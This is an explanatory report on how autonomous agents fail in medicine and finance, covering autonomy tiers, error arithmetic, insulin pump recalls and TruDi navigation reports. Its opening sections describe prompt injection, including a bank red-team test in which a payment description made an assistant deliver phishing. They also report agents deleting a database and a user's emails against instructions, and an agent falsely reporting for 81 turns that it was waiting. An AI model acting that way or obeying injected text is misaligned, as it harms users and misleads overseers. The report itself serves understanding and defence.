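# Reliability and Security Failures of Autonomous AI Agents in Medicine and Finance

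## What autonomous agents do, and how they fail

An autonomous agent is software that takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out without a person's approval. In medicine, such software sets drug doses and renews prescriptions; in finance, it trades shares, manages portfolios and moves money. A mistake can therefore harm a patient or affect a customer's account before anyone sees it. Companies use the word "agent" more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and autonomy scales, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so a product called an agent may still need a person's approval before it acts.

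### From input to action

Every autonomous agent repeats a cycle of input, decision and action. An automated insulin pump takes a glucose reading from a sensor, computes a dose and delivers it. Engineers call this a closed loop because each dose changes the next reading, which the pump uses to set the next dose. A card-fraud system handles one purchase at a time. A model estimates the likelihood of fraud from the amount, the merchant and the card's history, and the bank's software approves or declines the payment within milliseconds.

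Different kinds of system can make the decision. Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as "sell if the price drops below this figure". It fails when the rule is wrong, or when a sound rule is applied to a situation its author didn't foresee. A trained model, such as the fraud score, gets its behaviour from past data, and nobody wrote down the boundary between "approve" and "decline". A language-model agent connects a large language model, which produces text in response to text, to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment service. It works through a task in many steps that nobody specified in advance.

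The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* that AI researchers have for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple. The recorded failures in medicine and finance come from fixed rules, trained models and language-model agents, and lessons from one kind do not always apply to another. For example, a hidden sentence can redirect a language model but will not affect a rule that uses only prices, although a false price will.

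### Advice, approval and unsupervised action

Some software only advises a person, some prepares an action and waits for approval, and an autonomous agent acts without waiting. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, divide this range into five tiers, T0 to T4. At T0, a research tool drafts a summary that an analyst publishes under their own name. At T2, a loan agent pulls credit records and fills in the application, but pauses for approval before each write to the bank's systems. At T3, an agent closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades by itself and passes difficult ones to a person. At T4, an agent makes card-fraud decisions without approval, and a person learns of them afterwards.

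Human review means that a person checks a decision before or after it takes effect. Only the earlier check can prevent harm, and whether it does depends on how the person carries it out. To decide whether a deployment is T2, Hsu and colleagues would check the log for how long reviewers take and how often they edit or refuse proposals, rather than rely on a setting that requires approval. They also suggest inserting harmless but wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches. If reviewers click "approve" by reflex, the deployment counts as T3 whatever its configuration. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks agents by the role left to the user, raises the same worry about its "approver" level. At its top level, the user is an "observer" who can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

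Hsu and colleagues argue that more autonomy does not always mean more danger. People who watch a competent machine grow slow and inattentive, so an unsupervised system with a tested way of failing safely may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive supervisor. Safety then depends heavily on hard limits, such as caps on dose, order size or spending, that something outside the agent enforces and that the agent cannot change. Risk also depends on the kind of action the agent can take. On that measure alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read files as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

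### Error and manipulation

A reliability failure is unintended harm caused by a system's own error. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cautionary cases from the accountancy body, includes two clear examples. At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, a coding agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds while the founder watched. In the other case, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting. The agent had worked properly on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the instruction dropped out of the text the agent was working from, and it began deleting her emails.

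A security failure occurs when someone causes harm by manipulating the system, its inputs or its access. Attackers usually manipulate language models through prompt injection, which means placing text where the model will read it and treat it as an instruction. An attacker can type the text in directly or plant it in material that the model will process later. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions.

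Prompt injection exploits a basic weakness in how language models work, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Suppose a recruiter's software instructs a model to score a CV, then adds the CV. If the CV contains hidden text ordering the model to approve the candidate, the model has no built-in way to tell that this text is only data, because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Ordinary databases can keep commands and data strictly apart, but David C doubts that language models ever will, and so advises assuming that the model can be fooled and using conventional software to restrict what it can do.

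Strangers can easily plant such text in a bank account through the description field of a payment. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test their security firm ran at the digital bank bunq. The firm sent €0.02 to a customer account with an instruction in the description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description with the rest of the data and delivered a convincing phishing message. The attack still depended on the customer falling for the message, but it would not if the agent could make payments itself.

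Information injection is a subtler form of manipulation that misleads an agent with false but ordinary-looking content, such as fake news. Because this content contains no instructions, filters that look for commands won't detect it. The method also works against trained models and systems that follow fixed rules, if they take in the false content.

One event can involve both kinds of failure. Suppose a planted line in an invoice makes a payment agent send €500 to a thief, and after a network fault the agent sends the payment again. Manipulation caused the first payment and the system's own error caused the second, so a bank that fixed only one weakness would keep losing money. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that current tools for restoring a crashed agent can indeed let it reissue payments that have already gone out. In a single mistaken transfer,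 the crypto agent Lobstar Wilde responded to a stranger's plea for money and got the amount of tokens wrong.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability

p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of finishing a 50-step task without error. At 69 steps, the chance falls below 50%. To have a 99% chance of finishing 50 steps without error, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

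Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. Real agents depart from this in both directions. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs. If the steps were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the 20-job chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. The other likely reason is that a model that succeeds at the start of a chain tends to succeed at the rest.

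METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, gives similar evidence. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents therefore succeed on long tasks more often than p^n predicts, but an agent may get a whole class of patients or trades wrong every time, even if it tries again.

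Mistakes already in an agent's record can also make later mistakes more likely, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. In its manual analysis, about 20% of failures on one test of agents and 48% on another resembled this pattern. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated office that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The formula would treat those turns as 81 separate chances to succeed or fail, although one early error had determined the outcome of all of them.

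That run was extreme, though the pattern is common. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. (A language model did the annotating, so the percentages are only as good as its reading.)

### Expected loss

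A second formula covers many actions instead of one long task:

expected loss = actions × error rate × share not caught × loss per error

If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and gets one in every thousand wrong, it makes ten errors a day. If reviewers catch eight and each of the others costs $500, the expected loss is $1,000 a day. If the reviewers tire and catch only two, the expected loss rises to $4,000, even though the agent has not changed. Greater speed increases the number of actions, while a hard limit keeps down the loss per error.

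The average can still mislead. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. If 999 errors cost $1 each and the thousandth costs $1 million, the average is about $1,001, which is far from the cost of any actual error. A firm could run such an agent for months and see only the $1 errors. Errors may also arrive together. Many companies build their agents on a shared platform, and Hsu and colleagues warn that one bad component or one overly broad set of permissions would then appear in every agent at once. In that case, ten thousand actions would spread the risk much less than if their errors were independent.

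### Reliability as distinct from capability

A test score usually measures the share of tasks an agent completes, but not whether it would complete the same tasks again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks involving refunds and bookings. They scored consistency across runs, robustness to faults and rewording, and predictability, meaning whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They left safety, meaning how often and how severely agents broke rules, out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

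The researchers measure consistency as (2p − 1)^2, where p is now the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tasks. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same team posts updates, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the general-assistant tasks.

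In the tracker's table, the most accurate agents also tend to have higher reliability scores, which gives some support to the view that reliability will follow as models improve. How small the gains in reliability look also depends partly on how the team built its scale. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares five OpenAI coding agents and finds that the most accurate was also the most consistent. But across all five, the agents succeeded in 93% of runs while reporting an average confidence of 32%. A hospital or bank that used such confidence figures to decide which cases a person should review would flag nearly all of them.

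The gap between capability and consistency is clearer in newer models. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, against 36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 9. A programmer can use the best of five attempts, but an agent gets only one attempt at a dose or a wire transfer. Rabanser and colleagues accordingly argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and an unacceptable autonomous system. Their tests also leave out deliberate attacks, so a good reliability score is little evidence of security against an adversary who searches for inputs that make the agent fail.

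### Five questions to ask of every case

1. Who decided? The answer is often in dispute. ICAEW recounts a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had disrupted a cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role, which it said could have caused the same trouble with any tool.

2. Who could stop it? The founder of PocketOS was watching and could do nothing in nine seconds. Yue managed to switch off the computer. An off switch helps only if a person is quicker than the agent, whereas a hard limit works with nobody in the room.

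3. How soon did anyone notice? An error that repeats costs more with every action until someone does. With medical devices the first sign may be an adverse-event report, an unconfirmed report to a regulator that a device may have malfunctioned or harmed someone. A count of such reports is not a count of failures.

4. Could anyone undo it? A bank can lift a hold on a card, but Hsu and colleagues class the release of a wire transfer as irreversible. Resetting the software seldom repairs the damage: Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs.

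5. Who paid? Expected loss gives an amount and leaves out whose money, or whose health, it was. This bears on public backlash, meaning organised or widespread opposition after a failure, seen in protest, lost custom, lawsuits, suspensions or new rules. A trading firm that swallows its own loss may give outsiders little reason to object. A patient who never chose the software has a much better one.

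## Insulin pumps that set their own dose

Insulin is the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood and into the body's cells. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none, and some people with type 2 diabetes also need it as a drug. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures and death. Too little lets glucose rise, and someone with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for several hours can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. People who dose by hand have to balance these risks several times a day. In automated insulin delivery, software makes some of these dosing decisions and carries them out without waiting for the user's approval.

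### From glucose reading to dose

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. A control algorithm on the pump or a phone compares the estimate with a target and computes how much insulin to give. The pump pushes that insulin through a thin tube into the tissue under the skin.

Insulin pumps deliver a slow background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, which cover meals or bring down a high glucose reading. Tandem Diabetes Care, an American pump maker, calls its dosing software Control-IQ, or Control-IQ+ in newer versions. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Control-IQ+ can raise, lower or suspend basal insulin and add correction boluses. Control-IQ forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, adjusts delivery every five minutes, and can add an automatic correction up to once an hour.

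Most such systems are "hybrid" closed loops because the wearer still has to tell the software about meals. According to a product comparison by ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, wearers of Beta Bionics' iLet only have to say whether a meal contains their usual amount of carbohydrate, more than usual or less than usual. The iLet can then correct high readings as often as every five minutes, towards a target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood).

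Insulin acts slowly, which makes automated dosing harder. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after roughly 15 minutes, peaks after an hour or two and keeps working for three to five hours. The sensor adds another delay, because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, and glucose takes some minutes to get there from the blood. Pumps cannot remove insulin once they have delivered it, so if glucose falls too far, the software can only withhold further doses, and the wearer has to eat sugar.

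### The correction formula

The basic sum is the one that people do when they dose by hand:

dose = (reading − target) / correction factor − insulin still active

The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. With a factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a target of 110 mg/dL and no insulin still active, if glucose is truly 250 mg/dL, the formula gives (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units, which lowers glucose by about 140 mg/dL, to the target. Commercial algorithms add forecasts and basal adjustments, but they depend just as much on the glucose reading.

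Now suppose that true glucose is 100 mg/dL and the sensor wrongly reads 250. The formula still gives 2.8 units, about three times the 0.92 units that would bring this person down to 54 mg/dL, a level that doctors treat as seriously low. The same straight-line arithmetic puts glucose at −40 after the full dose, which is impossible. The arithmetic breaks down well before zero, as the liver releases glucose and the person eats something or collapses.

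The last term in the formula, which subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses, prevents a much worse overdose. When the sensor still reads 250 five minutes later, an algorithm without that term would order another 2.8 units, and after an hour of such doses the wearer would have received 33.6. Subtracting the 2.8 units still active makes the second dose zero. But if the sensor stays stuck at 250, the subtraction only slows the overdose. Once a quarter of the first dose has worn off, the formula allows another 0.7 units, and further doses follow for as long as the false reading lasts.

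A cap on each correction limits the harm, at a price. The table applies the same simple arithmetic to one correction.

| Largest correction allowed | Result if true glucose is 100 and the sensor reads 250 | Result if true glucose is 250 and the sensor is right |
|---|---|---|
| No cap (2.8 units) | Below zero on paper: severe hypoglycaemia | 110 |
| 1.5 units | 25 | 175 |
| 1 unit | 50 | 200 |
| 0.5 units | 75 | 225 |

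The only cap in the table that prevents hypoglycaemia also leaves a real high in blood glucose almost untreated. Limiting how often the pump may give a correction dose, as Control-IQ does, eases this trade-off because a wearer who gets one unit an hour has some time to notice that something is wrong. But if the same faulty code calculates the dose and checks it against the cap, the cap may fail too.

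The low-glucose alarm depends on the same sensor as the dosing, so it won't sound when the wearer's glucose is 50 mg/dL but the sensor reads 250. The independent checks are symptoms, such as shaking and sweating, and a fingerstick test with a separate meter, but a wearer who is asleep may not notice the symptoms or do the test.

A falsely low reading makes the pump give too little insulin. If true glucose is 250 but the sensor reads 60, the formula gives (60 − 110) / 50 = −1 unit. The pump can't withdraw insulin, so it gives no correction and cuts or suspends the basal supply. A dose cap doesn't help, because it only limits doses that are too large. The low alarm does sound this time, but it prompts the wearer to eat sugar, which raises glucose further. The harm usually builds over hours, so there is more time to catch it, but the wearer can't tell from the displayed reading that glucose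 is high.

### False readings and faulty dosing software

The largest recent sensor failure was of this second kind. In November 2025, Abbott announced a correction covering about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors in the United States, after internal tests showed that some could read too low (Abbott, 2025). The company traced the fault to one production line and estimated that about half of the sensors had already been used or had expired. It had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 in the US, and seven deaths, none in the US. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists reports of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. Such reports don't establish that the sensor caused the harm.

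Most of this was probably not a failure of autonomous agents, because the wrong decisions that the FDA lists are human ones: eating too much carbohydrate, or skipping or delaying insulin. But the same sensors can also send readings to an insulin pump. Pharmac, New Zealand's state drug-buying agency, lists the Libre 3 Plus as compatible with both insulin pumps it funds. Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a notice from a New Zealand network of medical practices, warns that falsely low readings could make Ypso pumps running the CamAPS algorithm cut insulin delivery while the wearer's glucose and ketones rose. It also mentions intensive-care admissions with ketoacidosis but doesn't give the number of those patients who wore such a pump, so the share of the harm caused by automated dosing is unknown.

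In New Zealand, the recall warning was also slow to reach some patients. The regulator, Medsafe, told clinicians in *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) that they did not need to contact patients, who would have received a message in the sensor's app. Some patients never received or understood the warnings, and in 2026 health services were contacting about 1,800 users directly. Pinnacle Health says suppliers had probably sent out some of the faulty sensors after the recall.

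Falsely high readings, the case in the worked example, have caused fewer reported injuries. Abbott recalled a small number of Libre 3 sensors for that fault in 2024, and the FDA listed two injuries and no deaths.

The clearest reliability failures of a closed loop are those in which the sensor works but the dosing software mishandles its data. In February 2025 Tandem found a defect that appeared when a pump temporarily lost contact with its sensor. The software estimates what glucose did during the gap, and it got the trend wrong if the reading at either end was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers only 85 units of one model, but the agency put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. Tandem told customers to switch the automation off and keep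 using the pump at its programmed rates, a fallback that few of the agents in this report have.

A second Tandem defect, from August 2025, reached far more people. Pumps paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor could deliver an unexpected automatic correction dose, with a risk of hypoglycaemia. RegDataLab (2025), a database of regulatory records, lists the recall as covering 122,958 units and puts it in the less serious Class II.

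The fallback can also go wrong, as it did with Beta Bionics' iLet pump. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026), two software versions could delay readings from the G7 sensor and then switch the pump to dosing without them. In that mode the pump still delivered basal insulin and any meal doses the wearer requested, but it no longer corrected highs or held insulin back during lows unless the wearer entered a fingerstick result. A wearer who relied on the automation could have gone to bed without realising that it had stopped. The recall covered 1,080 pumps, and the remedy was a software update.

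### Pumps that stop delivering

In the recalls with hundreds of reported injuries, the dosing algorithm was usually sound, but the insulin did not reach the patient. For example, in 2024 Tandem recalled version 2.7 of its iPhone app, which let users of the t:slim X2, a closed-loop pump, view its data and control some functions. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone's operating system relaunching it each time. The extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* records 85,863 affected devices in the US and 224 reported injuries by mid-April 2024, with no deaths. A later account in the medical-equipment magazine 24x7 gives 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations.

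The fault was in an accessory to a closed-loop pump, and the accessory had no part in setting doses. Tandem started the recall in March and asked users to install version 2.7.1. In August it warned that batteries might still run down and released version 2.8.2.

In 2026 Insulet recalled some of the pods for its automated Omnipod 5 system. The pods are small disposable pumps that stick to the skin, and their internal tubing could have a tiny tear that let insulin leak inside the pod. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* reports 476 serious injuries and no deaths as of 17 April.

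During such a leak, glucose rises and the formula calls for more insulin, which leaks as well. The algorithm also counts the leaked insulin as still active, so it subtracts insulin that never reached the body when calculating the dose. Eventually the doses may reach the cap on automated delivery, and the pump alerts the wearer. According to the FDA record, this alert comes from the delivery limit and does not detect the leak directly. A hard limit meant to prevent overdoses can therefore also reveal a leak, but not dependably, and Insulet acknowledged that a leak might trigger no alarm.

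Insulet announced another recall in May, this time for tears in the tube just above the skin. It covered two older Omnipod systems as well as the Omnipod 5, and the FDA reports 24 serious injuries in its second notice titled *Insulin Pump Recall*. A leaking tube harms people whether or not software sets the dose, and a closed-loop system may at least alert them.

Safety checks in Tandem's Mobi pump caused harm. Some software versions wrongly detected a fault in the motor that vibrates to alert the wearer, and the pump responded by shutting down, which stopped insulin delivery and cut its link to the glucose sensor. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, from late 2025, reports four serious injuries.

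A much larger recall followed a year later. Certain Mobi pumps could falsely detect a blockage in the insulin line, sound an alarm and suspend delivery until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Newsroom America (2026), citing an FDA announcement, reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October 2026. Tandem recalled the affected pumps and sent new instructions to everyone else who had a Mobi.

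Stopping is a sensible response to a real blockage, since pressure can build up in the line and release a burst of insulin when the blockage clears. But it also leaves the wearer with no insulin, and a person with type 1 diabetes who sleeps through the alarm may wake up ill. Hsu and colleagues would accept an unsupervised system that has a tested way of failing safely. A trading program can halt until morning, but an insulin pump has no state that is safe for long.

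Nearly all the injuries counted in these notices involve too little insulin: 1,248 for the Mobi, 860 for the Libre 3, 476 and 24 for the Omnipod, and 224 for the phone app. These products have very different numbers of users, so the counts can't be used to rank the faults by danger. The pattern of underdosing still makes sense, because caps, suspensions and shutdowns all reduce insulin, and engineers have many ways to stop an overdose but few to make sure a dose arrives.

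### Tampering

In June 2019 the FDA warned, in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), that strangers might be able to tamper with a range of older pumps, which exchanged radio signals with glucose meters, sensors and remote controls. The pumps were recalled because, according to an FDA record, an unauthorised person nearby could connect to one, change its settings and control the delivery of insulin. According to *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019), from the American College of Physicians, about 4,000 US patients might be affected. Medtronic could not update the pumps' software, so patients had to switch to another model.

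Nobody is known to have attacked a patient this way. AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019), from a US association of endocrinologists, said the FDA knew of no confirmed reports of harm at the time. The lack of reports is only partly reassuring, because an overdose sent by a stranger would look much like an ordinary dosing mistake, and a doctor would have little reason to suspect anything else. But an attacker had to be near the victim and had no obvious way to make money from the attack.

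Wearers of the recalled pumps largely set their own doses. Some patients valued these pumps for the openness that worried the FDA, because it let them connect a homemade control algorithm and build their own closed-loop system years before they could buy one.

A closed loop gives an attacker a second route, which is to falsify the glucose reading instead of sending the pump a command. If the pump accepts a false reading of 250, the algorithm itself triggers the 2.8-unit dose, even though every part of the system except the reading has worked as designed. This attack does not involve prompt injection, because Control-IQ and its rivals contain no language model.

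The most direct defence is authentication, where the pump accepts data and commands only from devices that have proved their identity, including the sensor as well as the remote control. The FDA says the newer t:slim X2 can communicate securely with compatible devices and confirm the commands it receives. Software can also check whether readings are plausible. Glucose doesn't jump from 100 to 250 in five minutes, so the software could require a fingerstick test before dosing on such a reading. An attacker could get round that check by raising the false reading gradually. Dose caps would still apply, because they work the same way whether the number came from a defect or a person.

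Medtronic had to replace its pumps in 2019, whereas Tandem and Beta Bionics have since repaired dosing software remotely, through the wearer's phone. But every connection that can carry a repair must also be secured, and Tandem's 2024 recall showed that a phone connection can stop a pump even without an attack.

### Compared with dosing by hand

The case for accepting these risks rests on randomised trials. In the six-month trial that supported Control-IQ's approval, people with type 1 diabetes who used the system spent 71% of their time with glucose in the usual target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. After statistical adjustment, that was 11 percentage points more than people using a pump and sensor without the automation, or more than two and a half extra hours a day.

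The iLet's trial lasted 13 weeks and included 219 people with type 1 diabetes aged 6 to 79. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, an insurer's review of the evidence, reports that HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over two to three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group. The comparison group kept its usual treatment, and some of its members already used an automated pump, so the trial probably understates the gain over dosing by hand. The insurer concluded that automated insulin delivery systems improve patients' health overall and that the reduction in hypoglycaemia is probably large enough to matter.

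Evidence for type 2 diabetes is newer. One study of the Omnipod 5 found large falls in HbA1c but had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention participants get. Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025) describes a later trial, 2IQP, as the first randomised trial to show a benefit in a large group of people with type 2 diabetes. The trial recorded no cases of ketoacidosis.

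There is less evidence on the emergencies themselves. Innolitics (2025), a database of FDA clearances, summarises a study of Tandem's software in which 1.7% of participants had severe hypoglycaemia and none had ketoacidosis. The rates in a US registry of people with type 1 diabetes were 6.1% and 2.8%. The comparison was not randomised, and the difference in severe hypoglycaemia could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The figures are therefore only weak evidence that automation prevents more emergencies than it causes.

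Trials of this size also can't rule out the kind of fault that leads to a recall. Tandem's app recall involved one reported injury for every 383 devices. If a fault injured people at that rate, a trial of 219 users would have a 56% chance of seeing no injuries. Trials also test only the hardware and software available at the time, and most of the recalls followed a bad production batch or a later software version. The recalls are therefore a better guide than the trials to what happens when a system fails, though the trials are good evidence that a working system beats the alternatives on average.

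People who dose insulin by hand also depend on devices. With Trividia Health's True Metrix, a fingerstick meter, the user reads a number and decides what to do. In 2026 the FDA warned that a software problem in the meter could lead to the wrong treatment, and *Find Alternative to Glucometer Linked With 114 Injuries* (2026) reports one death and 114 serious injuries linked to it by mid-January. The agency still told people to keep using the meter until they had another way to test, because dosing insulin without a reading would be worse.

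## Machine learning in surgical navigation: the TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use in sinus operations, only shows where an instrument is inside the patient's head. The surgeon decides where to move it, so TruDi is advisory software, not an autonomous agent like an insulin pump that gives a dose without asking its wearer. The company behind it added machine learning in 2021, reports of injuries followed, and two patients who had strokes have sued. Nobody alleges tampering, so if the system was at fault, this was a reliability failure. But the public evidence against it consists mostly of adverse-event reports, which are easy to misread, and untested claims in lawsuits.

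### How TruDi guides a surgeon

The sinuses lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. A surgeon working through the nostrils can't see behind the next wall of bone, so a navigation system shows the instrument's position on a scan taken before the operation.

The software first has to match the scan to the patient, a step called registration. ENTtoday's *Here are some new advances in sinus navigation systems* (2022) describes how the surgeon runs a tracked probe over the patient's face and the software lines up its contours with those in the scan. A sensor on the forehead then corrects for head movement. According to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, a pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The software calculates the tip's position from that current and marks it on the scan with an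 icon, updated ten times a second. In simulated operations, the position was off by about 1.1 mm on average.

If the registration slips or somebody has calibrated the instrument wrongly, the icon moves to the wrong place and the picture still looks normal.

In September 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced two machine-learning additions to TruDi (Acclarent, 2021). TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan so that the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument comes near one. TruPath draws the shortest route that doesn't cross bone. As described, neither feature tracks the instrument, so if TruSeg mislabels an artery, the surgeon may get no warning, but the instrument's icon should still appear in the right place.

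### The reports and the lawsuits

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of AI in medical devices, which Tuoi Tre News also ran as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in its first three years or so on the market, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After AI was added to the device, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked spinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

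The two stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had surgery in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. The stroke became apparent only after she had left hospital. Donna Fernihough alleges that one of her carotid arteries "blew" during an operation in May 2023. Her suit also claims that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. (That figure means little without knowing what the company was measuring.)

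The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are weak evidence of how the system performs for other surgeons. He was also a paid consultant to Acclarent. According to Fernihough's suit, he had warned the company of unresolved problems, but Reuters could not establish whether he did.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injury.

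### Other explanations for a misplaced icon

Integra has a stake in that answer, but the public record gives some support to what it says about the AI. If the usual complaint is a wrong position, the obvious possible causes are the tracking, the registration and the instruments, all of which were in the system before 2021.

RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020) lists a 2019 Acclarent recall of 14 suction instruments whose calibration made the system display the wrong tip orientation. Acclarent began a much larger recall in November 2021, about six weeks after the AI launch. According to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), it covered 1,543 wrongly calibrated suction instruments, and the possible harms included damage to the carotid artery. Any difference between reports from before and after the launch may therefore partly reflect the discovery of this fault.

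Software can misplace the icon too. In September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using a scraping instrument, the TruDi curette, with one version of the navigation software, because the tip was not where the screen showed it. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and doesn't mention AI. This complicates Integra's defence, because an update that adds machine learning also changes ordinary code, and a mistake there could shift the icon even if the trained model works perfectly. One of the suits alleges that the product was arguably safer before the software changes that brought in AI, which could be true even if the AI itself was not at fault.

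Imprecision is also a common complaint about sinus navigation generally. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) found 1,565 FDA reports on these systems from 2018 to 2022, with 427 mentions of imprecision and 14 leaks of spinal fluid. Leaks were far more common in reports of imprecision than in reports of other device faults (odds ratio 16.5, though the confidence interval is wide, from 3.7 to 74). A misplaced icon is therefore a plausible cause of the injuries in the TruDi reports, and this error can occur without machine learning.

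### From reports to risk

The rise from eight reports to 100 looks damning. The periods differ in length, but even per year the increase is about ninefold. A count of reports, though, is the product of three quantities:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

Only the middle quantity is the risk to a patient, and the published counts don't separate it from the others. All the numbers in this table are invented except those in the last column, which match the real totals.

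| Invented scenario | Operations | Problems per 100 operations | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 8,000 | 1 | 10% | 8 |
| After: five times the risk | 20,000 | 5 | 10% | 100 |
| After: the same risk | 40,000 | 1 | 25% | 100 |
| After: half the risk | 80,000 | 0.5 | 25% | 100 |

The number of operations using TruDi plausibly grew, because the product launched only in 2018 and the early period included 2020, when hospitals postponed much non-urgent surgery. How much its use grew is unknown.

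The share of problems that get reported may have risen as well. Acclarent asked customers to report any problems when it wrote to them about the 2023 recall. A surgeon who has just read such a letter is more likely to report a misplaced icon than to restart the system and carry on. Lawsuits can have the same effect. The Reuters article may well inflate later counts, though it can't have inflated the one it reported. The law firm Morgan & Morgan's *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits* invites patients with complications to come forward even if they aren't sure that TruDi was to blame. A jump in reports during 2026 would therefore be very weak evidence that the product had become worse.

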